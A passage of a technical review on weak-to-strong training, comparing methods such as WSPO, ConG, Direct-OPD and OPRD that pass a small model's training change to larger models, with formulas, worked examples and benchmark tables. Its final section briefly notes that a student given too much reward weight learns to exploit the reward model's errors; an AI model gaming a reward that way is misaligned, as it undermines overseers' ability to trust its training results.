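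Zhou and colleagues tested the search on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's own. Using Zephyr-7B before and after DPO as the small pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate, corrected for answer length, from 34.4% to 37.9%, although Zephyr won only 13.2%. Choosing the best of four complete answers by the same score gave 36.6%, so most of the gain didn't require scoring partial answers.

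Emulated fine-tuning is a simpler alternative that applies the target formula one token at a time, multiplying the large model's next-token probabilities by a power of the weak model's ratio. With the Zephyr pair, it gave Llama-2-70B-chat a win rate of 15.5%, compared with 16.2% for the unguided model and 19.1% for the search. Whether the log-ratio helps can therefore depend on how a method uses it.

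The paper's appendix also reports a small experiment in training models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the true score. The team first trained GPT-2 on preferences generated from the classifier's scores. It then trained two larger models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the log-ratio of GPT-2's probabilities after and before its preference training as the reward. The larger models ended up scoring higher than the trained GPT-2. Giving the reward every five tokens, instead of once at the end, made training faster and the final scores higher. Zhou and colleagues call these results preliminary, and tone is easy to transfer, since changing a few words is often enough.

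### Matching the change on existing responses

Weak-to-strong preference optimisation (WSPO), the method of Zhu and colleagues, trains the student without reinforcement learning. It takes a fixed set of responses and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{s(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{w_1(y\mid x)}{w_0(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The loss is zero when the student's log-probability has changed by $1/\gamma$ times as much as the weak model's, so $\gamma$ equals $1/\lambda$. The main experiments on general instructions use $\gamma=0.1$. If training doubled the weak model's probability of some response, the student should then become about 1,000 ($2^{10}$) times as likely to give it. The loss leaves out the constant that makes the target probabilities sum to one, on the assumption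 that it stays close to 1. Each prompt needs only one response, with no rejected response to pair it with.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and transferred the change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They tested the 7B model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge model compares its answers with those of an early GPT-4. Its win rate rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. Training the 7B model directly on the same preferences with DPO gave at most 39.3% across the six values of $\beta$ they tried, which is below its starting score.

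The student also kept its mathematical ability, scoring 77.9% on GSM8K both before and after WSPO. The weak model scored 59.8% before DPO. Imitating the weak model might have lowered the student's score. When *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* fine-tuned the newer Qwen2.5-7B on a smaller model's answers, its GSM8K score fell from 80.4% to 75.3%. Zhu and colleagues mainly compare WSPO with DPO rather than with imitation of the weak model.

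Two further experiments help explain the gain. In one, the team trained the student only on responses that UltraFeedback marks as rejected. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the score still rose from 34.4% to 40.3%, compared with 45.2% when the student was trained on the preferred responses. More than half of the gain remained when the training text was poor, so that part must have come from the weak model's log-ratios.

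In the other experiment, the "weak" pair was the 7B base model's own checkpoints from before and after DPO. DPO had raised its Arena-Hard score from 4.7% to 11.2%. Transferring the change back to the earlier checkpoint gave 10.9% at $\gamma=1$ and 15.3% at $\gamma=0.1$, so some of WSPO's lead over DPO comes from exaggerating the change. Exaggeration can't easily explain the whole lead, because the same student reached 27.7% with the 1.5B pair at $\gamma=0.1$. But the log-ratios also depend on how far DPO moved each model, so using the same $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee equally strong training.

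### Using the contrast to write better examples

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* introduces a method called ConG, which uses the log-ratio earlier, while the weak model is writing the training examples. It chooses each token by contrastive decoding, from the distribution

$$p(y_t)\propto\frac{w_1(y_t)}{w_0(y_t)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the trained weak model's ordinary output. Lower values favour tokens that training made more likely, and the experiments use 0.4 and 0.5. The method considers only tokens whose probability under the trained copy is at least a tenth of that of its most likely token. This excludes odd tokens whose ratio is large only because both copies give them low probability.

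The paper offers a proof that more contrast always gives a higher implicit reward, but the proof adds a factor of $w_1^{1-\alpha}$ to the formula. Without that factor, the claim can fail. For example, more contrast would lower the reward if training only sharpened the weak model's existing preferences. However, more contrast did raise the reward in the paper's measurements.

The first stage fine-tunes the student on the contrastive responses. The second stage trains it with DPO, with the contrastive response as the preferred one and the student's own response as the rejected one. The fine-tuned student is the reference model. Because the first stage is plain imitation, comparing it with imitation of ordinary weak outputs isolates the effect of the contrast. The table gives the average of four win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

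| Training of the student | Qwen2.5, 3B → 7B | Llama 3, 3B → 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the weak model before DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Imitating the weak model after DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Tao and Li's method | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| Imitating contrastive responses | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive responses, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Imitating the trained weak model's ordinary outputs barely helped. Contrastive decoding added 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama, and the DPO stage added just under 5 for each. Part of Qwen's gain may reflect longer answers, since its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 21.7 points but by only 10.7 after correcting for length. The results hardly changed when the weak and strong models came from different families; with Llama as the weak model, the Qwen student averaged 51.7.

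The researchers used an explicit reward model to train the weak model, although the paper presents ConG as a way to do without one. They had the weak model write five responses to each prompt and kept the best and worst according to ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The information that improved the 7B student therefore came originally from a model slightly larger than the student, by way of the 3B weak model.

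WSPO did badly in these experiments, averaging 25.6 for Qwen and 18.1 for Llama, well below the untrained students. The test was unfair to the original method because the researchers replaced its training responses with samples from the weak model, which they acknowledge made it worse. The low scores are simple to explain if those samples came from the trained weak model. A model's own outputs are, on average, ones that training made more likely, so the WSPO loss would push the student towards the weak model's text, which is close to the imitation the method was meant to avoid.

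### Rewarding the student's own tokens

WSPO and ConG both train on responses that somebody else wrote, at least in part. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, apply the reward to the student's own writing instead. Their weak models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. This is expensive for a large model, which has to write a great many long solutions. Their method, Direct-OPD, runs the reinforcement learning on a small model and transfers the result. In its ideal form, the student maximises

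$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{w_1(y\mid x)}{w_0(y\mid x)}\right]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,s\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the weight on staying close to the student's starting model. The optimum is the target formula with $\lambda=1/\kappa$.

In practice, the student writes up to 2,000 tokens of a solution. At each position, the two weak copies score the tokens that the student considers most likely, and the reward for a token $v$ is

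$$r_t(v)=\log\frac{w_1(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{w_0(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, with more weight on tokens to which the student already assigns high probability. No program checks the student's answers at this stage, but the reward still depends on the checks made during the weak model's training.

The main weak pair is R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning. The tests are the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

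| Model | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pair, 1.5B | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Like Direct-OPD, ordinary on-policy distillation trains on the student's own text, but it makes the student imitate the trained weak model's probabilities. It lowered R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to roughly 50%, about the level of the weak model. With the same weak model, Direct-OPD raised the score from 56.7% to 63.1%.

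PGR would be misleading for the two larger students because they outscored the weak model before any training, and PGR would count that lead as recovered gap. Feng and colleagues instead compare Direct-OPD with reinforcement learning applied directly to the large model. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps and transferred the change to R1-Distill-7B at several points. From step 600 onwards, the resulting students outperformed a 7B model trained directly with reinforcement learning for a similar amount of time. On 32 graphics processors, all 1,500 steps took about 160 hours for the small model and 320 hours for the large one, while each transfer took about 4 hours on 8 processors. In another test, transferring a change from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, both without their step-by-step "thinking" mode, gave 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same level as direct reinforcement learning on the 4B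 model.

These gains are real, but the test is small. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B's gain of 5.1 points on the 2024 papers means it solved one or two more problems, averaged over 32 attempts. The team also compared different training lengths on the same problems, which may make the length they chose look better than it is.

Feng and colleagues also transferred the change from Nemotron-1.5B to QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 from 48.3% to 59.0%. But the teacher, QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, scored 72.5%, far above the student, so the result shows that the method works with another source of reward, not that a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

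The reward became less useful late in long solutions. When the student wrote 6,000 tokens during training instead of 2,000, its preferences moved further in the direction of the weak model's change, but its average accuracy on the two exams was 45.6% instead of 48.8%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the later text is unlike text the weak models handle well, so the log-ratio there is large but unreliable.

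### Reward scales above 1

A scale $\lambda$ above 1 makes the student change more than the weak model did. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, study this as an extension of on-policy distillation, which minimises the KL divergence from the student to a teacher $\tau$. For any reference model $\rho$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\rho),$$

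because the two terms in $\rho$ cancel. Distillation is therefore the same as training on the reward $\log(\tau/\rho)$ with a KL penalty of equal weight. Multiplying the reward by $\lambda$ changes the optimum to

$$\pi^*\propto\rho\left(\frac{\tau}{\rho}\right)^{\lambda}=\tau\left(\frac{\tau}{\rho}\right)^{\lambda-1}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the student copies the teacher regardless of the reference. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the student ends up between the reference and the teacher. Above 1, it moves past the teacher in the direction from the reference to the teacher, which the paper calls reward extrapolation, or ExOPD.

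In the main tests, the teacher was at least as capable as the student. One student, Qwen3-4B, learned from copies of itself that had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. With $\lambda$ above 1, a single student outperformed all of these teachers. Extrapolation also beat ordinary distillation when a 30-billion-parameter teacher trained smaller students.

The formula shows why these results don't carry over directly to a weaker teacher. By default, the reference is the student's own starting model. Suppose the student gives the right answer to a two-choice question a probability of 0.7 and a weaker teacher gives it 0.4. Distillation at $\lambda=1$ lowers the student's probability to 0.4. Extrapolation pushes the student past its teacher, lowering the probability further as $\lambda$ grows, to 0.26 at $\lambda=1.5$.

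WSPO and Direct-OPD avoid this problem because their ratio compares the weak model with its own earlier copy, and their penalty keeps the student near its own starting point. A larger $\lambda$ therefore exaggerates only what the weak model's training changed, including any mistakes that training introduced. WSPO's $\gamma=0.1$ corresponds to $\lambda=10$, while Direct-OPD's default settings keep $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 2.

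### Whether the weak model's limits carry over

The main objection to all of these methods is that a small model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. If it never solves a certain kind of problem, the program that checks its answers never rewards it there, so the way training changes the model contains no direct information about how to solve such problems. A student that follows this change might then improve only where the weak model did.

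Feng and colleagues reply that the student receives the reward implied by the weak model's change, not the weak model's behaviour. This fully answers the objection in the ideal case described earlier, in which the weak model reaches the exact optimum and its log-ratio reproduces the original reward. A real weak model is probably furthest from that ideal on responses it rarely produced in training.

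Direct-OPD could also mislead a stronger student even if the weak model did reach the optimum. By the formula from weak-to-strong search, a token's reward measures how much it improves the weak model's own chances of finishing well. Suppose a problem can be solved by a short, clever method or a long, routine one. Before training, the weak model picks the clever method 40% of the time. It gets the right answer in 10% of attempts with the clever method and 60% with the routine one. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and $\beta=1$, optimal training lowers its use of the clever method from 40% to 28%. The token that begins the clever method then has a reward of $-0.36$, and the token that begins the routine one has a reward of $0.19$. A stronger student might succeed 90% of the time with the clever method and 70% with the routine one, but these rewards would still steer it towards the routine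 method.

The later rewards would make up for this over a complete solution, because every correct solution has the same total reward. But Direct-OPD credits each token only with its immediate reward, and the student often stops writing before it reaches an answer. None of the experiments measures how often this happens, so it remains a theoretical reason to expect some limit.

Comparing how much the weak model and the student improved gives a rough empirical test. Win rates and accuracies are easier to change near 50% than near 0% or 100%, so the table also shows the factor by which the odds of success changed.

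| Method and test | Weak model | Student | Weak model's odds | Student's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with Zephyr, Llama-3-70B, AlpacaEval 2 | 7.5 → 13.2 | 34.4 → 37.9 | ×1.9 | ×1.2 |
| Search with Tulu 2, Llama-3-70B, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.0 → 9.5 | 34.4 → 39.1 | ×1.1 | ×1.2 |
| WSPO, Qwen2-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 2.4 → 4.0 | 39.7 → 49.6 | ×1.7 | ×1.5 |
| WSPO, Qwen2 base models, Arena-Hard | 0.9 → 2.6 | 5.3 → 29.0 | ×2.9 | ×7.3 |
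| WSPO, Llama 1B → 8B, Arena-Hard | 12.6 → 11.2 | 48.3 → 57.2 | ×0.9 | ×1.4 |
| ConG, Qwen2.5 3B → 7B, Arena-Hard | 33.8 → 44.3 | 40.1 → 61.2 | ×1.6 | ×2.4 |
| Direct-OPD, R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 28.5 → 51.3 | 56.7 → 63.1 | ×2.6 | ×1.3 |
| Direct-OPD, Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 28.5 → 51.3 | 72.5 → 77.6 | ×2.6 | ×1.3 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the strong model as amplifying the weak model's improvement, and use the Qwen2-Instruct models as their example. But the odds of winning changed by about the same factor for both models, although the strong model's score rose 9.9 points and the weak model's rose 1.6. Other results support their description better. The Llama weak model became slightly worse on Arena-Hard after DPO, yet using its change as the reward improved the 8B student. The weak model had improved on AlpacaEval 2, from 19.6% to 23.3%, so its training had taught it something useful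 that Arena-Hard didn't measure. The factor of 2.9 for the Qwen2 base pair is uncertain, because 0.9% of 500 prompts is only four or five wins.

In mathematics, the students gained much less than the weak model. One likely reason is that a large model can already write the kind of answer that judges prefer and only needs to do so more often, but a competition problem it can't solve may require something the small model never learned. The students may also have already known much of what the small model learned. WSPO also amplifies the weak model's change far more than Direct-OPD does.

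Other evidence suggests that the weak model's ability matters. ConG improved a 7B student more when the contrastive responses came from another 7B model rather than a 1.5B one. With WSPO, the 1.5B model raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 49.6% on Arena-Hard, while a 0.5B model whose own score had not improved after DPO still raised it to 45.0%. Zhu and colleagues also tried to transfer the whole difference between Qwen2-1.5B's base and instruction-tuned versions to the 7B base model, but the student's score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%. They take this as a sign that the student first needed better knowledge from ordinary fine-tuning.

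Another limit comes from the implicit reward itself. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit rewards from DPO with explicit reward models trained on the same preferences. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five kinds of data that differed from it, the implicit rewards were on average 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response, and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

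That study, from September 2024, used ordinary preference data and didn't train a stronger model on the rewards. It also doesn't cover weak models trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, as in Direct-OPD. But a strong student's writing is unfamiliar to a small model, so the small model's implicit reward is likely to be less accurate on it. A developer who already has an explicit reward model, as in ConG, should also test it directly on the strong student's responses, because passing its judgements through a small model may make them less accurate.

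## Rewards that do not come from the weak model

In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks answers without the weak model. The strong model can then learn from problems that the weak model gets wrong.

Burns and colleagues posed a problem in which nobody can reliably check the strong model's work. A verifier changes the problem, because a developer could ignore the weak model and train the strong one directly by reinforcement learning. Beating the weak model or naive fine-tuning is then little evidence that the weak model helps. It is useful only if it makes training with the verifier faster or raises the final score, and a method can speed up training without raising the final score.

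### Filtering the weak model's solutions

The simplest use of a verifier is to discard the weak model's wrong answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen2.5 models write step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. They then fine-tuned larger students on all the solutions, only those with a correct final answer, or only those with a wrong one. Training on only the correct solutions amounts to weighting each solution by a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

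| Teacher → student | Before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B → 7B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 7B → 14B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 14B → 32B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Filtering added 1.1 to 5.2 points, or 5% to 26% of each student's total gain. Even training on solutions with wrong answers raised scores by at least 13 points. Some of that improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Before training, the 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing among four options would give 25%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because the filter favours easier problems, which the teacher solves more often.

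Filtering mattered much more when the teacher was very weak. A teacher with 0.5 billion parameters scored 32.2% on MATH. Training the 7B student on all of the teacher's solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%.

The unfiltered solutions also depended partly on a verifier, because all of these teachers had already been trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers. A 32B model without that training was a worse teacher than the 1.5B model with it. The 7B student scored 67.2% on MATH after learning from the 32B model and 71.2% after learning from the 1.5B model.

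Yuan and colleagues also compare their students with the same models trained by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Students trained on correct solutions averaged about 1.4 points more than the GRPO models at 7B, 1.5 less at 14B and 2 more at 32B. Each model answered each question once, and one of the five tests has only 40 questions, so the two approaches are roughly level. Fine-tuning the 7B student took about a twenty-fifth of the time GRPO took, but the teacher had to be trained first.

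### Adding teacher matching to a verifier's reward

A filter limits the student to problems that the teacher can solve. Reinforcement learning on the student's own answers removes this limit, and a second term can still draw on the teacher. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, add on-policy distillation to GRPO, so the student maximises

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,w),$$

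where $w$ is the teacher. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities.

With a plain reward $r$, the optimal student is again the teacher reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the student gives the right answer to a two-choice question a probability of 0.6, while a weaker teacher gives it 0.1. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and $\beta=1$, the optimal probability is 0.23, so training makes the student worse even though the verifier is perfect. With $\beta=0.2$, the optimal probability is 0.94. GRPO rescales its rewards, which changes these numbers but doesn't remove the conflict between the reward and the teacher's labels.

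The two terms can conflict even on a correct solution if the teacher would rarely write it. GRPO raises the probability of every token in the solution, but the matching term lowers the probability of any token that is more likely under the student than under the teacher. When Xu and colleagues removed the matching term from correct solutions, accuracy stayed about the same and answers became more than 10% shorter. Their best results came from reducing $\beta$ gradually, so that the student imitated the teacher more at first and learned more from the verifier later.

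These experiments used teachers that were larger and better than the students. A 1.5B student's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.4% to 54.6% with GRPO alone, 56.1% with distillation alone and 57.2% with both. Its 7B teacher scored 72.5%, so moving towards the teacher usually improved the student. Once a student has caught up with a weak teacher, moving towards that teacher may not improve it.

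### On-policy reverse distillation

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) drop the matching term. Their method, OPRD, trains the student on the verifier's reward and uses the weak model only to enlarge part of each update.

The student writes eight answers to a problem, and the verifier scores them. Each answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average. For each token $y_t$, the ordinary policy gradient is

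$$g_t=A\,\nabla_{z_t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $z_t$ contains the student's logits, the raw scores that it turns into next-token probabilities.

Two frozen copies of the weak model, from before and after its own reinforcement learning, then process the same text. Subtracting the earlier copy's logits from the later copy's gives the teacher's shift. OPRD centres this shift by subtracting its average over all tokens. The result equals the log-ratio that Direct-OPD uses as a reward, up to a constant. OPRD then scales the shift to length 1, which leaves only its direction $d_t$.

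The last step measures how far the student's gradient points along that direction, $u_t=d_t^\top g_t$, and amplifies that part:

$$\tilde g_t=g_t+\lambda_t u_t d_t.$$

Amplification multiplies the component of $g_t$ along $d_t$ by $1+\lambda_t$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The factor $\lambda_t$ is the amplification strength, usually 0.5, not the weight of a reward term.

Suppose only three tokens are possible and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It chooses the first, and the answer is correct, with an advantage of 1. The gradient is $(0.5,-0.3,-0.2)$. If the weak model's training raised the first token's logit and lowered the second's equally, then $d_t=(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, and the gradient's component along it is $(0.4,-0.4,0)$. Adding half of this component to the gradient gives $(0.7,-0.5,-0.2)$, so the student learns faster to prefer the first token to the second.

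If the weak model's training had favoured the second token instead, $d_t$ and $u_t$ would both change sign, so their product and the update would stay the same. At full strength, the verifier alone therefore determines which token the student should favour, and the weak model affects only which token comparisons the student learns faster.

OPRD sets $\lambda_t$ to 0.5 from the start where the student's gradient agrees with the teacher's shift, but where the gradient opposes the shift, it raises $\lambda_t$ from zero to 0.5 over the first 30 updates in mathematics and 75 in logic puzzles. The verifier scores whole answers, so when an answer is right by luck, its bad steps are rewarded too, and the student takes many bad steps early in training, while it is still weak.

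Park and colleagues tested the two halves separately. Amplifying only agreement produced rapid gains, but then the answers kept getting longer and the scores fell. When they amplified only opposition, the scores dropped close to zero. Amplifying both fully from the start avoided these failures, but early progress was much slower than with the warm-up.

### What the proof covers

The update can also be written as $\tilde g_t=(I+\lambda_t d_t d_t^\top)g_t$. This matrix stretches vectors along $d_t$ and leaves perpendicular ones alone, so it never turns a non-zero vector into zero. The amplified gradient therefore vanishes exactly where the original one does. In other words, the amplification preserves the stationary points, at which training has no reason to move. It also follows that

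$$g_t^\top\tilde g_t=\|g_t\|^2+\lambda_t u_t^2\ge\|g_t\|^2,$$

so a small enough step still improves the verifier's objective, with at least as much guaranteed progress as before. A matching term has neither property, because it can keep moving the student towards the teacher after the verifier's gradient has reached zero.

The proof applies to the logits of one fixed response. Park and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over to the network's weights, which all tokens share. Contributions from different tokens can cancel in the original gradient but not in the amplified one.

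The warm-up creates another gap, because during it the weak model supplies a direction of its own. Suppose the student chooses between two tokens with equal probability and the choice has no effect on the reward. Lucky and unlucky answers push it equally in both directions, so the average gradient is zero. If OPRD amplifies only the pushes towards the token that the weak model's training favoured, the average is no longer zero, and the student drifts towards that token. The paper derives this effect and gives it as a reason for phasing in the other half. The slow start without a warm-up suggests that this direction from the weak model accounts for much of the early speed.

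### How much sooner the student improves

The main tests paired a 4B Qwen3 teacher with an 8B student on mathematics and logic puzzles. Further tests used an 8B teacher and a 14B student for programming, and a 3B teacher and a 7B student for visual tasks that require tools. Within each test, all methods started from the same student and used the same problems, number of attempts and number of updates.

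The teachers had already been trained with GRPO, so they started out better than the students. On AIME 2024, for instance, the teacher scored 42.5% and the student 25.6%. The teachers were "weak" in size and relative to what the students could later achieve. OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO and raised scores at early checkpoints by up to 22.7 points.

The next table gives average scores for each group of tasks. For the trained students, each figure is also an average over five checkpoints spread across training.

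| Tasks | Student at start | Teacher | GRPO | On-policy distillation | KDRL | OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 5.0 | 44.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 |
| Programming | 27.7 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use | 54.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 67.5 |
| Logic puzzles, four teachers | 5.0 | 44.7 | 47.7 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 58.8 |

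In the last row, four 4B teachers each specialised in one kind of puzzle, and an 8B student trained on a mixture of all four kinds. OPRD reached the teachers' level with 55% fewer updates than verifier-only training on the same mixture, and the final student outperformed each teacher on that teacher's kind of puzzle.

The mathematics result may overstate the benefit. The researchers switched off Qwen3-8B's "thinking" mode, but they note that longer answers may bring back some of that mode's abilities and cause sudden jumps in the score. Base models show less of this effect, and with them OPRD's average lead over GRPO on the same four tests was 3.5 points instead of 12.5.

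Fewer updates also don't reduce computing by the same proportion. Each OPRD update took 12% longer than a GRPO update when answers were equally long, so a 33% saving in updates becomes a saving of about 25% in time. Training the teacher takes additional computing, and the programming teacher had gone through 435 updates, nearly three times the student's 150.

### Whether the final score is higher

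An average over checkpoints reflects both how fast a student improves and how well it scores at the end. A student that scores 60 at all five checkpoints averages 60, while one that scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 averages 40, although both finish at 60. The table below therefore gives the averages alongside what Park and colleagues report about the end of training.

| Task | Average over training, GRPO → OPRD | Final score with OPRD |
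|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.4 → 51.9 | Reported as higher than GRPO's; size not tabulated |
| Knights & Knaves | 54.2 → 73.3 | Higher; about 88% in one run, far above GRPO |
| Quantum Lock | 36.2 → 51.1 | Higher in the four-teacher experiment |
| String Manipulation | 35.5 → 42.2 | Higher in the four-teacher experiment |
| Countdown | 41.3 → 54.1 | Higher in the four-teacher experiment |
| Zebra puzzles | 35.4 → 39.1 | Reached GRPO's plateau sooner; no higher plateau reported |
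| Color Cube | 48.3 → 72.4 | 52.5%, below GRPO, with the usual reference; 89.5% with a later one |
| Binary Matrix | 56.5 → 66.8 | 81.5%, below GRPO, with the usual reference; 96.0% with a later one |
| Programming | 35.8 → 40.1 | Ahead on all four benchmarks by update 90; final lead not tabulated |
| Visual tool use | 64.4 → 67.5 | 70.0%, above the teacher's 67.7%; final GRPO score not tabulated |

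The reference is usually the earlier copy of the weak model. On Color Cube and Binary Matrix, that choice made the shift favour shorter answers too strongly, so the averages in the table come from runs with the later copy as the reference.

Knights & Knaves, in which the model must work out who is lying, gives the clearest evidence of a higher final score. The run that reached about 88% used a teacher that scored 29.0%, so the teacher's accuracy didn't cap the student's. With the same teacher, amplifying along the teacher's shift helped much more than amplifying along the direction that would make the student match the teacher.

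But a higher score when training stops may still reflect only faster learning, because GRPO might catch up in a longer run. In one experiment with a large teacher and a 1.7B student, GRPO was still improving after 150 updates. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from about 25% at that point to 35% after 240 updates, while OPRD had passed 41% by update 150. None of this establishes that weak guidance raises the score that verifier training would eventually reach. On Knights & Knaves, the guidance also had less and less effect as training went on, because the student's gradient became closer to perpendicular to the teacher's shift.

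The scores are also uncertain because repeating the training runs was too expensive. Resampling the trained models' answers changed the averages in mathematics and logic by about half a point or less, but that doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a second training run.

OPRD can't help a student that almost never succeeds. If all eight answers to a problem fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and there is no gradient to amplify. This happened often when an 8B teacher guided a 1.7B base model on Knights & Knaves. OPRD, GRPO and KDRL all stayed below 20%, while on-policy distillation, which needs no reward, reached 40.5%. A student larger than its teacher is less likely to fail every attempt, but it could on hard enough problems.

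### Comparison with other weak-to-strong methods

Park and colleagues also ran several competing methods with the same 4B teachers and 8B students. The table gives the average score for each method over AIME 2024, Knights & Knaves and String Manipulation. The teachers averaged 44.0.

| Method | What the student learns from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OPRD | Verifier, with updates amplified along the weak model's shift | 60.8 |
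| S2L-PO | Verifier, applied at first to the weak model's answers and later to the student's own | 54.2 |
| W2S-OPD | Weak model's shift | 49.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues' filtering | Weak model's correct solutions | 48.6 |
| On-policy distillation | Weak model's probabilities | 45.7 |
| GRPO | Verifier alone | 45.4 |
| Direct-OPD | Weak model's shift | 37.8 |

W2S-OPD adds the weak model's shift to the student's starting logits and trains the student to match the result, which is the implicit-reward target formula with $\lambda=1$. W2S-OPD did better than GRPO on these averages but levelled off near the teacher's score, which is consistent with it passing on only what the weak model learned. The two best methods both combine a verifier with the weak model, so their results can't be attributed to either one alone.

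Direct-OPD scored below the teacher here, although it improved strong mathematics students in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Park and colleagues used the original paper's settings instead of tuning them for the new models, and they describe the method as sensitive to the relative strength of the transferred shift, so this result is weak evidence against Direct-OPD in general.

### Training only the weak model with the verifier

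A developer who can't afford to train the strong model can still use a verifier to train the weak one. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a weak model to take turns reasoning with a frozen copy of itself, and reward the weak model when the copy's final answer is correct. They then replace the copy with a stronger model, also frozen. The verifier's information reaches the strong model only through the text the weak model writes.

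On 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, this raised the best score of Inkling, a large model, from 78.1% to 81.6%. Kimi K2.6, from a different family, gained 11.5 points, but the comparison favoured the pair because the paired procedure ended the reasoning and requested an answer at the length limit, whereas Kimi alone had to finish unprompted. In a smaller test with a 4B Qwen student, the trained partner changed accuracy from 96.9% to 96.1% in mathematics and from 81.2% to 82.8% in logical reasoning, a difference of one or two questions out of 128 in each.

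## How much weight to give the reward, and what happens with too much

A verifier rarely gives a wrong answer a high reward, so training can rely on it heavily. A reward model learned from weak preferences makes many more mistakes, so a developer has to decide how strongly the student should follow it. The developer controls this through the reward weight λ, the KL penalty and the length of training. The student mostly copies the teacher's errors if the reward has too little influence, and learns to exploit the reward model's errors if it has too much.

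### What each setting controls

The two weights are easiest to compare when the student chooses between one right and one wrong answer. Suppose it maximises λ times the expected reward, minus its KL divergence from the teacher $w$, minus κ times its KL divergence from its own starting model $s$. If $\Delta$ is the right answer's reward minus the wrong answer's, the best student has

$$\log(\text{odds})=\frac{\log(\text{odds}_w)+\kappa\log(\text{odds}_s)+\lambda\Delta}{1+\kappa}.$$

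The table gives the resulting probability of the right answer when the teacher's probability is 0.4, the student starts at 0.7 and the two rewards differ by 1.

| λ | κ | Reward favours the right answer | Reward favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
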